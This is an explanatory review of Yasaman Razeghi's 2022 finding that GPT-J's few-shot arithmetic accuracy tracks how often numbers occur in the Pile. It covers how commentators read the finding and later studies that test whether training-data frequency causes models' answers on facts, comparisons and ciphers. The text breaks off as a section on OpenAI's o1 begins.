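# How Yasaman Razeghi's Term-Frequency Findings Were Used in the Debate over Memorization and Reasoning in Language Models

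## The 2022 correlation and how it was first read

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. It learns from pretraining data, a body of writing far too large for anyone to read through, and picks up abilities that nobody trained it for directly, such as simple arithmetic. A common way to draw out these abilities is few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the real question and the model continues the pattern without any retraining. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 got 76.9% of two-digit additions right even without examples.

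A correct answer alone doesn't show how a model reached it. A model that gives 432 for 24 × 18 may have carried out something like multiplication, repeated that exact equation from its pretraining data, or relied on looser regularities, such as which numbers tend to appear near each other. People use the word "memorization" both for exact recall and for reliance on looser patterns, which explains some of the disagreement over the study described below.

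Yasaman Razeghi, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, approached the question through the training data. A model that has learned to multiply should do about equally well with numbers that are common in that data and numbers that are uncommon. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, found that three openly available models did much better with the common ones, in some cases by more than 70 percentage points.

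### Counting numbers in the Pile

Razeghi and her co-authors needed models whose pretraining data outsiders could search, which ruled out GPT-3. EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, had released both its models and their training data. That data, the Pile, is an 800-gigabyte collection of English documents from 22 sources. The researchers did most of their work on GPT-J-6B, which has six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and repeated the arithmetic tests on the smaller GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-Neo-2.7B.

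Razeghi and colleagues counted how often every integer of up to six digits occurs in the Pile, and how often two or three terms occur together within a five-word window. Then they used fixed templates to turn common numbers into questions, such as "What is 24 times 18?" They gave the model 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 solved examples before each question and averaged the results over five random choices of examples.

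Two of the 11 tasks were addition and multiplication of numbers below 100, with 10,000 questions each. Two more used the same sums and products but replaced the operation with "#", so the model had to infer its meaning from the examples. The other seven were conversions between units of time, from minutes into seconds up to decades into years, with at most 100 questions each.

To summarize the results the authors defined a performance gap, Δ. Take a set of terms, say all the numbers that can serve as an operand. For each one, record its frequency in the pretraining data, ω, and the model's average accuracy on all the questions that contain it. Sort the terms by ω. Then

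Δ = Acc(top 10% of terms by ω) − Acc(bottom 10% of terms by ω)

A Δ of zero means the model does as well with the rarest tenth as with the most common tenth. The same formula works when ω counts pairs, such as both operands, or an operand and the correct answer. With a hundred possible operands, the single-operand Δ compares about ten numbers with about ten others. "Rare" is relative here, since even the least common of these numbers occurs millions of times in the Pile.

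Razeghi and her coauthors illustrated the correlation with two neighboring numbers, 23 and 24. GPT-J correctly answered 432 for 24 × 18, but it answered 462 for 23 × 18, when the product is 414. Across multiplications by every number from 0 to 99, its average accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher with 24 than with 23. The number 24 appears more often than 23 in the Pile, but multiplying by it is hardly any easier for someone who knows the method.

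### The size of the gap

With two solved examples, GPT-J got 25.5% of the multiplications right, and Δ for a single operand was 69.2 points. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so the model must have got at least 69% right for the most common tenth of operands. Sorting by the co-occurrence of both operands raised Δ to 83.9 points, and sorting by that of operand and answer raised it to 87.0.

The model could mostly add, by contrast, though frequency still had a real effect. Two-shot accuracy on addition was 80.6%, and the single-operand gap between the most common and rarest tenths was 29.2 points. If accuracy rises with frequency, as it did in the paper's plots, the most common tenth scored at least the average, so the model still got more than half of the rarest tenth right.

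On the conversions, extra examples helped chiefly with the common cases. Going from two examples to sixteen lifted accuracy on hours into minutes from 19.4% to 42.8%, while the gap for the pair of number and unit went from 62.0 points to 79.0. The exception was decades into years. With two examples the model got 76.5% right with a gap of 47.4 points; with eight it got 99.6% right and the gap was zero. The authors' guess is that tacking a "0" onto a number is simple enough for the model to generalize, though they concede that they may have counted the wrong thing for this task. (A model with every answer right has a Δ of zero whatever its method.)

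They also took the gap's growth with more examples as a sign that the model was drawing on patterns in its pretraining data. This growth was less consistent than the gap itself. The gap grew for most of the conversions, but in plain addition it shrank from 29.2 points with two examples to 17.9 with sixteen. The two smaller models got fewer answers right, and most of their correct answers involved frequent numbers.

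The study has two sets of figures. The team posted a preprint, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, in February 2022 and changed the design before the paper appeared at the EMNLP conference in December. In the preprint, the second operand ran only from 1 to 50, and the software split the Pile into words at white space. The published version let both operands run up to 99 and used a more careful tokenizer.

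| Task | Solved examples | Published accuracy | Published Δ | Preprint accuracy | Preprint Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 25.5% | 69.2 | 35.9% | 77.6 |
| Addition | 2 | 80.6% | 29.2 | 88.2% | 16.8 |
| Minutes into seconds | 2 | 25.5% | 60.0 | 25.5% | 62.5 |
| Decades into years | 2 | 76.5% | 47.4 | 76.5% | 38.8 |
| Decades into years | 8 | 99.6% | 0.0 | 99.6% | 0.0 |

*Δ is in percentage points, sorted by a single operand for arithmetic and by the pair of number and unit for conversions.*

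The conversion accuracies are identical in the two versions, so the changes in their Δ most likely come from the recount alone. Some of these changes are large. For decades into years with two examples, the gap sorted by number, unit and answer dropped from 43.1 points to 20.0. With a hundred questions or fewer, each end of the ranking holds about ten, so Δ can change a lot when a few numbers change rank. The overall pattern held after the recount, but the individual conversion figures are less reliable than the arithmetic ones, where each operand's score averages over many questions.

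### What the authors did and did not claim

A model that has learned to reason with numbers should not do much worse on less common ones. These models did, which suggested that they lacked some part of that ability. Razeghi and colleagues stated the premise cautiously. They wrote that a gap of zero "may be a necessary condition" for reasoning, which current models did not meet, but probably not a sufficient one, because "what exactly constitutes 'reasoning' remains ill-defined". They were firmer in their practical advice that nobody should claim a model reasons until they have shown that its performance is robust to the effect of pretraining. Searching the data for long exact copies of test questions, as GPT-3's developers had done, would miss an effect that occurs at the level of single numbers.

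In both versions, the authors write that they are "not making a causal claim" and warn that confounders may remain. For instance, common numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. The preprint made a stronger claim in its introduction, which described the correlation with single-number counts as something "which should not happen if the model is performing reasoning". The published introduction drops that clause, and the new title narrows "Reasoning" to "Numerical Reasoning".

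The published version also addresses the objection that the model may be able to multiply but represent the rarer numbers too poorly to recognize what it is multiplying. The authors first reply that numerical reasoning requires recognizing numbers, so a model that cannot do so lacks the skill anyway. This more or less settles the matter by definition, and a person who stumbles over Roman numerals may still know how to multiply. Their second, stronger reply is that the model had seen even the rarest of these numbers millions of times.

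The most important addition was a control for exact recall. Frequent numbers appear in more written-out products, so the whole effect might have come from products the model had memorized. The authors first found that accuracy rose with how often all three numbers in a product appeared together. They then removed every triple that the model answered with more than 85% accuracy, treating these as probably memorized. Accuracy on the remaining questions still depended strongly on how common the operands were, both singly and in pairs.

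This control counts a product as "memorized" if the model reliably gets it right, so it can't distinguish memorized products from ones the model reliably computes. It would also keep a half-remembered product that the model got right four times in five. Removing the best-answered questions usually flattens a trend of this kind, but the trend survived, so exact recall of a few well-known products is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The control doesn't show how the model arrives at the other answers. A cleaner test would have removed the triples that occur most often in the Pile, regardless of how the model answered them.

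Razeghi and her coauthors did not rule out a looser kind of memorization. In their review of related work, they cite a finding by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues that memorized training examples strongly influence a model's predictions on similar items, and they call this a plausible explanation of the frequency effect.

### The first readers

The first people to comment in public had only the preprint, which had the bolder sentence and lacked the control. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, tweeted "Incredibly important result" but didn't interpret it. Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, called it a "quite interesting analysis". He described the finding as a correlation between few-shot arithmetic performance and how often the numbers occur in the training set, which claimed no more than the paper did. Murray collected both tweets in *Machine Learning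 'Street Talk' Podcast Features Reality Check*, written for the Irvine computer science school.

The strongest reading came from the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, whose episode *#73* (2022), released on 7 April, was an interview with Razeghi and her adviser Sameer Singh. Co-host Keith Duggar thanked them for a paper that "directly strikes at and proves it's not doing reasoning". Tim Scarfe, the other host, called it "a bit of a reality check". Machine Learning Street Talk went further than either host in the episode description, claiming that Razeghi had "demonstrated comprehensively" that language models do well at reasoning only because they memorize the dataset.

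Duggar's "proves" requires two assumptions. The first is that indifference to frequency is strictly necessary for reasoning, where the authors wrote only that it "may be". The second is that frequency itself, rather than something correlated with it, causes the errors, which the authors expressly declined to claim. The episode description also adds a mechanism that the preprint had not tested, memorizing the dataset. If this means exact recall, the control in the published version is evidence against it as the full explanation. The description also extends a result about numbers and units of time to "reasoning tasks" in general. Murray's own summary for the university makes nearly the same claim, qualified by one word: the models do well "maybe because they've memorized the dataset".

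The podcast's description also makes two smaller mistakes. It says accuracy was "linearly correlated" with occurrence, but the plots put frequency on a logarithmic axis, so a straight line means that each tenfold increase in frequency adds a similar amount of accuracy. It also says Razeghi showed this "for the first time", but she told Murray only that her group was "among the first", and the paper cites earlier experiments in which frequency affected how models learned facts and verb forms.

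### "A kind of 'memorization'"

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell read the study more carefully in her essay *Can Large Language Models Reason?*. She wrote that the models appear to lack a general ability for arithmetic and to rely instead on "a kind of 'memorization'", which she defined as matching patterns of text from pretraining. Her quotation marks and definition make clear that she means memorization in the looser sense, so the published control is not evidence against her claim. She also quoted the study's warning that evaluations of reasoning are hard to interpret without the pretraining data.

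Mitchell's claim that a "general ability" is missing goes beyond the paper. It fits the multiplication results, where GPT-J could solve almost no problems outside the common numbers. It fits addition less well, because GPT-J probably got more than half the sums right even for the rarest operands. But she also wrote that models may solve problems "at least in part" by matching patterns, and she endorsed the view that memorization and reasoning can lie on a continuum.

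She also pointed out that people, too, reason better about familiar things, which may be the best objection to the necessary-condition argument. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave people and several models the same three kinds of logic problem, all newly written to keep them out of the models' training data. On the easiest kind, content made no detectable difference to accuracy. When judging whether a syllogism was valid, both people and models tended to accept an argument because its conclusion was believable. On the Wason selection task, which involves choosing the cards one must turn over to check a rule, both did better with a realistic rule than with an arbitrary one.

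Believability differs from term frequency, so this is an analogy, not a direct test of Razeghi's result. Still, a standard that requires performance to be independent of content would exclude much human reasoning. Mitchell answered that people can reason abstractly when they have the time and the incentive. The data from Lampinen and colleagues only partly support this. People who took longer over the Wason task did better, but mainly on the realistic rules. The paper also cites earlier work in which mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians scored below 50% on the arbitrary version. People and models seem to differ in degree, since it is hard to imagine a numerate adult with pencil and paper whose accuracy at two-digit multiplication drops by 69 points between common and less common numbers.

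The study has since become a standard reference, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2024), a survey of reasoning behavior in language models, lists it. Other writers have disputed the general conclusion that people drew from results like it. The essay *Against LLM Reductionism* grants that models are "in a sense" pattern matchers that often rely on memorization, but objects to calling them "just" pattern matchers. It argues mainly against Marcus, who had described such models as pattern-matching machines without cognitive models of the world.

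The essay takes its evidence from other studies. In one, Google researchers trained a model further on technical text until it solved about half the problems in a hard mathematics benchmark. They searched the training data for the 100 problems it did best on and found none of them, and changing the wording or the numbers did not hurt its performance. In another, a tiny network first memorized the answers to a set of additions that wrap around at 113, then much later learned a general method that worked on additions outside its training data. Neither case conflicts with Razeghi's correlation. The tiny network shows that this type of model can learn a real algorithm for arithmetic, but not that GPT-J had learned one for products. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025), a position paper, takes a middle view that it calls "context-directed extrapolation", in which models' abilities go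 well beyond parroting but fall short of the advanced reasoning that people are capable of.

### Razeghi's own position

In 2022, Razeghi spoke more mildly than her hosts. She told Murray that the models' performance is "pretty sensitive to statistics from the pre-training data" and that this raised serious concerns about how robust their reasoning was. She also said she hoped more people would consider the pretraining corpus when evaluating models.

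Razeghi, Ivison and colleagues next studied which parts of the training data give a model which abilities, in a 2023 workshop paper, *Backtracking Mathematical Reasoning of Language Models to the Pretraining Data*. They took Pythia, another open model trained on the Pile, and trained it further on selected slices of that data. After training on school-style mathematics questions with answers, the model scored 89.0% on two-digit addition and 44.5% on three-digit addition, compared with 62.5% and 4.5% after training on a random slice. The team had removed test questions that also appeared in the mathematics slice, so exact recall from the extra training does not account for the gain. But accuracy fell from 12.8% to zero on word problems that the model had to solve in written steps. Training on computer code had roughly the opposite effect, slightly improving accuracy on word problems and lowering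 it on two-digit addition. The team concluded that mathematical data alone does not explain reasoning ability. They had tested only one model, with 2.8 billion parameters, and described the work as at an early stage.

By 2024 Razeghi had extended the question to models that handle images as well as text. In *Plot Twist*, she, Dasgupta and colleagues asked such models elementary questions about charts, such as what range an axis covers, to see whether good benchmark scores reflected an understanding of the figure. Her doctoral thesis, *Evaluating Foundational Models Using Insights From Their Pretraining Data* (2024), brings together this work, the frequency studies and Snoopy, a tool that lets other researchers look up how term frequencies relate to a model's performance.

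At a seminar in Irvine on 25 November 2024, Razeghi argued that models which excel on benchmarks "can fail on basic, trivial reasoning tasks" and cautioned against overly optimistic readings of their scores. As she had in 2022, she recommended looking at the pretraining data before interpreting a score.

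## Studies of whether frequency causes the answers

Numbers that people write often are also generally easier to calculate with. Small numbers give short answers with little carrying, and round numbers mostly involve adding zeros. Size and roundness are therefore confounders. They make a number both more common and easier to multiply, so accuracy would rise with frequency even if frequency itself had no effect. The ten or so most common operands in Razeghi's multiplication test probably include 0, 1, 2 and 10. If so, part of the accuracy gap between common and rare operands exists because anyone would find the common ones easier. Comparing 23 with 24 avoids the problem of size, but that is only one pair.

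Frequency and size are hard to separate in human arithmetic too. *A Rule-Based Computational Model of Cognitive Arithmetic* (2017) describes a simulated learner that memorizes multiplication tables in which small numbers come up more often. Like people, it then retrieved answers faster when the numbers were small. An apparent effect of size may therefore come from practice, so researchers can't isolate the effect of frequency simply by subtracting the effect of size.

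Another candidate is tokenization, the splitting of text into chunks before a model processes it. The *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) lists both tokenization and corpus frequency as things to control for when comparing numerical answers. It cites evidence from Singh and Strouse that a leading model's arithmetic errors depend on how numbers are split. But frequency may act partly through tokenization. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that tokenizers tend to keep common words whole and break rare ones into pieces. If the same is true of numbers, adjusting for tokenization would remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure.

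The most direct way to test whether frequency causes the answers is to change how often a term occurs in the training data, retrain the model and see what happens. Razeghi and colleagues recommended such interventions. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, had already tried this for grammar with BERT, an early language model. They removed 60 verbs from the training text and put them back at frequencies they chose. This let them separate how common a verb form is from how common it is relative to its singular or plural counterpart, two quantities that normally rise together. But retraining a large model is expensive, so other researchers looked for methods that didn't require it.

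### Facts: estimating the effect without retraining

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, describe Razeghi's findings as "correlational in nature" and try to test for causation in models' factual predictions. They gave prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in ___" to 32 BERT-type models, which fill in a missing word using the words on both sides of it.

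A model might fill this blank correctly because it saw that exact sentence in training. It might also pick the place that most often appears with "was born in", regardless of who the person is, or the place that most often shares a sentence with Obama, even if the question is about something else. The team wanted to know how much each of these three factors contributes to the model's answers.

They began with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each factor to everything it directly influences. In theirs, facts about the world influence which names occur together, this influences which sentences people write, and those sentences shape the trained model. The team drew the graph from their own understanding of the process. Given the graph, a standard procedure determines which confounders, Z, they need to hold fixed to isolate the effect of a factor X on an outcome Y:

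P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

Here "do(X)" means setting X deliberately, as in an experiment, rather than observing the value it happened to have. The formula compares cases with the same value of Z, then averages the results, weighting each value of Z by how common it is. For the link between subject and object, Z was the number of sentences containing both, sorted into five bins.

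The researchers also matched cases. In the training text, the web browser Safari appears in 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google, so they compared how often a model answered "Apple" and "Google" to the same prompt about Safari. Because the term that appears most often with a subject is often the right answer, they added 194 prompt templates for which it probably isn't, such as "Safari was sold to ___". With this design, a model that always answered correctly would show a subject–object effect of only 0.23 points.

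| Model | Exact sentence | Pattern and object | Subject and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| 25 retrained copies of BERT-base (average) | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 4.89 | 6.47 | 16.52 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

*Estimated effects, in percentage points, from Elazar and colleagues.*

BERT-base was 18.54 points more likely to give an answer because it appeared with the subject more often than any other answer did. Memorization of exact sentences had a much smaller effect than these co-occurrences, though the test counted a sentence as new if even a comma differed. Models with random, untrained parameters showed almost no effect from subject–object co-occurrence, so the effect comes from training. Its size depended heavily on the kind of fact. Averaged over the 25 copies of BERT-base,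 it was 57.64 points for capital cities and 0.01 for occupations.

These results assume that there are no unobserved confounders, an assumption the team calls "strong and untestable". If famous pairs also tend to appear in clearer sentences, for example, the estimated effect of co-occurrence would include some of the effect of clarity. The added prompts also include negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of ___". A model that handles "not" badly will answer "France" even if co-occurrence has no effect.

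### Facts: counting and deleting documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, first posted in 2022, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied larger models and retrained one. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. In a hand check of 300 such "relevant" documents, 33% contained the answer to the question and another 27% had some useful information. The counts are therefore rough, but accuracy followed them closely. On the TriviaQA question set, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant documents went from 10 to 10,000.

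Kandpal and his coauthors also tested whether questions about obscure things are simply harder. They used another question set, Natural Questions, in which five people had answered each question with the relevant text in front of them, and scored each person against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. This shows that the rare questions are not harder to understand, but because people could read the answer in the text, it doesn't show how hard the facts are to remember. When the researchers gave the models the right passage as well, the models showed the same pattern as the people.

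Next the team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web corpus called C4, and then trained another on C4 without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The sample had 100 questions from each range of document counts, and removing the matching documents deleted about 30% of C4. Both models did badly on questions that had few relevant documents in the full corpus, but the second model did much worse than the first on questions that had many.

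This is good evidence that the models learned the answers from documents of this kind. It is weaker evidence about frequency, because the team reduced every question's document count to zero and never compared, say, a hundred documents with ten thousand. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, and the team looked only at questions whose documents they had removed, so the results don't separate the effect of the deletion from that of the shorter training. Such a large deletion also changes much else about the corpus, including its mix of subjects.

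Kandpal and colleagues also counted the documents that mention only the question's subject and those that mention only its answer. Both counts predicted accuracy across the whole question set, but neither did among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. Well-known names appear alongside more names of every kind, so the single-name counts probably predicted accuracy only because they correlate with co-occurrence.

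Razeghi's counts of single numbers could likewise be stand-ins for how often numbers appear together. The number 24 appears in more written calculations than 23 partly because it is more common overall. Her accuracy gaps grew when she ranked questions by pairs of numbers, which fits this reading. But a model that has learned to multiply can work out 24 times 18 without having seen both numbers in one document, whereas nobody can work out Dante's birthplace from his name. The frequency of a single number might still matter for arithmetic by giving the model more practice with it. Testing this would require repeating Kandpal's check using only multiplication questions whose numbers rarely occur together.

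In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) ran a more precise retraining experiment on facts. They started from early points in the training of the one- and seven-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open model. They picked facts that the model had learned during a short stretch of training, replaced the documents in that stretch that mentioned both subject and object, and trained it again. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the object stopped the learning completely, but this required changing between 17.3% and 43.7% of the documents. Adding co-occurrences of subject and object made the model learn some facts sooner. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either direction, so the edits hadn't just made the model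 better or worse overall.

Co-occurrence therefore helps cause models to learn facts, but it isn't the only cause. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the model may connect two names through a chain of other documents, or that the pair may have appeared together earlier in training.

### Rare facts in newer models

Repetition plausibly matters because each training step adjusts the parameters to make the text just processed more likely. In expectation, a fact's share of this adjustment is proportional to its share of the corpus, and Badhe and colleagues explain that later steps can overwrite what the model learned from a rare fact. In 2022 this problem looked nearly impossible to overcome. From the rate at which BLOOM models improved with size, Kandpal and his coauthors calculated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM-176B, to match people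 on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. (Their introduction says one quadrillion, which is a thousand times smaller.)

That forecast varied only size, but later models changed in much more than size. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text before it. By this measure, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts. They counted a fact as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them asked in reverse.

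Rarity still mattered, but mainly for recalling stored facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. When it had to answer at once, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. This gap of about 21 points fell to 12.5 when the model could write out intermediate steps before answering.

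Calderon and colleagues measured rarity by page views because outsiders can't search these models' training data. But a fact that appears in Wikipedia is not especially obscure, and models can still do badly on specialized knowledge. The survey by Badhe and colleagues cites a medical test in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant signs.

### Comparisons: changing the frequencies directly

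Comparing two things falls between recalling a fact and doing arithmetic. To say whether France or Brazil is larger, a model needs to know something about both areas and judge which is greater. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose this task because shortcuts lead to different answers. A model that picked the country mentioned more often in OLMo-2's training data would choose France, with about 212 million mentions to Brazil's 67 million, but Brazil is some 15 times larger.

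The researchers trained small models, with 163 million parameters, from scratch on about a billion tokens of text. Models this small don't learn the task from ordinary text, so the team mixed in artificial sentences that correctly state which of two countries is larger. At regular points in training, they fitted a statistical model to predict which country the language model would pick:

P(picks the first) = σ(b + w₁ · log(n₁/n₂) + w₂ · log(v₁/v₂))

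The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The n's are how often each country has appeared in training so far, and the v's are the true areas. The constant b measures any preference for the country the prompt names first, or last if b is negative. The team then left out one term at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. Larger countries also get more mentions, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales, so area and frequency are confounded here too. Including both in the formula helps separate their effects.

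When artificial sentences made up 0.1% of the data, the small models went through three phases. At first they tended to choose the country that had appeared more often in the data. This tendency peaked at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000, when they began to choose a country by its position in the question. From about step 2,500, their choices increasingly matched the countries' true areas. The models skipped the position phase when the data had ten times as many artificial sentences, and never got beyond it when the data had a tenth as many or none.

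Chan and colleagues then evened out the frequencies. The most common country had about 6,800 times as many mentions as the least common in their usual mix, but only 11 times as many in the most even version. The early preference for common countries nearly vanished, and the correct answers came sooner and more reliably. Comparing countries by economic output gave a similar result. For people's birth years, the distribution in the artificial sentences mattered more than the distribution in the ordinary text, perhaps because the ordinary text mentions any one person only rarely.

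Exact recall can't explain the correct answers. In a separate run, the team left a random fifth of the country pairs out of the artificial sentences, and the model's choices on these pairs eventually matched the true areas about as closely as its choices on the other pairs. The "correct algorithm", as Chan and her coauthors call it, might still be simpler than retrieving two areas and comparing them, since a model that had learned a rough ranking of countries would pass this test too. Even late in training under the usual mix, the models remained more accurate when the right answer was the more common country.

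This is the clearest evidence that frequency itself affects a model's answers in a task that requires more than recall. The team acknowledges one weakness. Evening out the countries' frequencies meant choosing different documents, which also changed the subject matter, with less about American politics, for instance, and more about Madagascar.

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) argues that uneven frequencies can help a model by giving it an order in which to learn things, so even frequencies may not always be better. In its experiments with artificial data, when frequencies were even, increasing model size barely reduced prediction error up to a critical size, after which error dropped sharply. These experiments measured overall prediction, so they don't contradict the result on comparisons.

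Chan's team checked whether larger models follow the same course by examining training checkpoints of OLMo-2 in four sizes, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, all trained on natural text. On the country-area question, all four sizes showed the frequency phase and then the position phase. Only the two largest went on to learn the task, the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion tokens and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion.

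The team gave the largest model nine comparisons, each in two versions, such as "larger" and "smaller". At the earliest saved stage, frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices in 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine "smaller" versions, where the more common name is usually wrong, so the model wasn't just showing partial knowledge of the answers. Nobody altered the data for these larger models, so the causal claim applies only to the small ones.

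### Arithmetic: the missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied how often particular numbers occur in a general language model's training text and then tested its arithmetic. Razeghi's 2023 follow-up changed the kind of text instead. The closest experiment used small models trained only on mathematics. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained them to find the largest number that divides two others, with inputs of up to a million.

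When Charton drew the training numbers evenly from that range, 90% of them were above 100,000, and a model using ordinary decimal notation learned to recognize 13 of the first 100 possible answers. When Charton made small numbers more common, so that one-digit numbers appeared as often as six-digit ones, the model learned 48. The test numbers still came evenly from the whole range, so most of them had six digits. The models did better on this test even though only about a sixth of their training numbers now had six digits.

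Frequency affected what these models learned, but practice with common small numbers carried over to rarer large ones, so accuracy on a number didn't depend only on how often that number had appeared. The models built up a list of divisors during training and answered with the largest one on the list that divided both numbers, which is not a fully general method. They were slow to add rare answers to the list, but for some ways of writing the numbers, Charton sped this up by adding a small share of training examples with evenly distributed answers.

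*Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) reports a similar attempt to change training frequencies, using the Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers and, for odd numbers, triples them and adds one. Making the rare, difficult cases more common in training did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse, so those cases were probably hard for some reason other than their rarity.

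A proper test of whether frequency causes Razeghi's result would be hard to design. Swapping 23 and 24 throughout a corpus would reverse their frequencies, but it would also introduce errors, such as false sums and statements that a day has 23 hours. Researchers could instead add or remove whole documents, as Chan's team did with countries, but they would risk changing the corpus's subject matter along with the frequencies of its numbers.

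## Tests with altered tasks and unseen questions

Developers rarely publish the training data of their leading models, so outsiders can't count terms in it as Razeghi did with the Pile. They can still change the test and measure how accuracy changes. Some researchers have altered the task to a rarer version that can be solved by the same method. Others have kept the task but written new questions, to find out whether models did well on the old ones only because they had seen them before.

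### Predicting errors from next-word prediction

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that a model's mistakes can be predicted from its training. They reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word (autoregression) should lean toward probable text, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant.

One of their tasks was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13, called rot-13, turns "Stay here!" into "Fgnl urer!", and a shift of 2, or rot-2, turns it into "Uvca jgtg!". Counting back two letters is, if anything, easier than counting back 13. But rot-13 is about 60 times more common than rot-2 in internet text, because people use it in online forums to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences in rot-13 and 2% in rot-2. It decoded 82% in rot-1 and 76% in rot-3,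 the other two common shifts, but less than 3% in each of the rest.

The team then used only rot-13 and varied how likely the answer was. GPT-4's accuracy was 51% when the answers were sentences like "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" but 13% when they were strings like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

McCoy and his coauthors explain this with Bayes' rule. The model has to find the most probable output for a given input, and

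P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

In one test they changed the last word of the bridge sentence to "owl", which rot-13 encodes as "bjy". Only "owl" produces "bjy", so the first term should be zero for every other word and the second term shouldn't matter. But a trained network's estimates are never perfect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it puts the first term at 0.9 for "owl" and 0.01 for "own", and that "own" is a thousand times likelier to end the sentence. The product of the two terms is then about 11 times larger for "own", and GPT-4 did write "own". The team claims only that models should behave roughly as if they calculated the two terms separately, not that they actually do so.

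This gives three factors that should affect accuracy:

- **Output probability** matters whenever the model is at all unsure of the answer.
- **Task probability** matters because a model that has seen few examples of a task will estimate the first term badly.
- **Input probability** can matter for a similar reason, but less often, since networks usually cope with new inputs that resemble familiar ones.

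The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, came out in 2024 and covers five models and 11 tasks. The first two factors had clear effects on most of the tasks that tested them. Input probability had little or no effect on most tasks, but it had a large effect when models had to recall public figures' birthdays.

A rare task might also just be harder, and sorting provides a good check on this. Mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in text as mentions of reverse alphabetical order, and in the 2023 tests GPT-4 scored 80% on alphabetical sorting and 32% on reverse alphabetical sorting. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%, so reversing an order is not hard for it in general.

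### From counted terms to estimated probabilities

McCoy and colleagues couldn't search GPT-4's training data, so they used public collections of text to estimate how common a task was, and GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate how probable a sentence was. This extends Razeghi's idea from single terms to whole tasks and to sentences that nobody has written before. The estimates are less certain than Razeghi's counts. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the collection they searched, but GPT-4 did better on rot-1 and rot-3. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents.

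They also controlled for the size of the numbers, one of the confounders in Razeghi's result. They asked models to count the items in lists, and compared accuracy on lengths that are at least twice as common in text as the numbers just above or below with accuracy on those neighboring lengths. The average size was the same in both groups, but accuracy was much higher for the common numbers. Roundness doesn't explain the difference either, since counting 30 things is no easier than counting 29. A model would produce this result if it estimated the length and then wrote a familiar number, which would fit the bias toward probable outputs that the team predicted.

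The paper's preprint lists Razeghi's study among those that connect a model's behavior to specific training examples. This is slightly inaccurate, since she counted terms and didn't trace answers to particular documents. The journal version more aptly cites her study as a case from arithmetic in which input probability has a large effect.

McCoy and colleagues reason that input probability should matter only when a model depends on experience with that specific input. If so, Razeghi's finding would mean that GPT-J's multiplication depended on experience with particular numbers, which is close to memorization in the looser sense. Some of the effect may also come from output probability, or how familiar the answers were, because her largest gap for multiplication came from ranking questions by how often an operand and the answer appeared together.

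The claim is only that some things are harder for a model, not that models can't do them. GPT-4 did much better at decoding ciphers when asked to work step by step, but common shifts and likely answers remained easier.

### The same tests on a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model trained further, usually by rewarding correct answers, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 was an early example. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave a preview version of o1 some of the same tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

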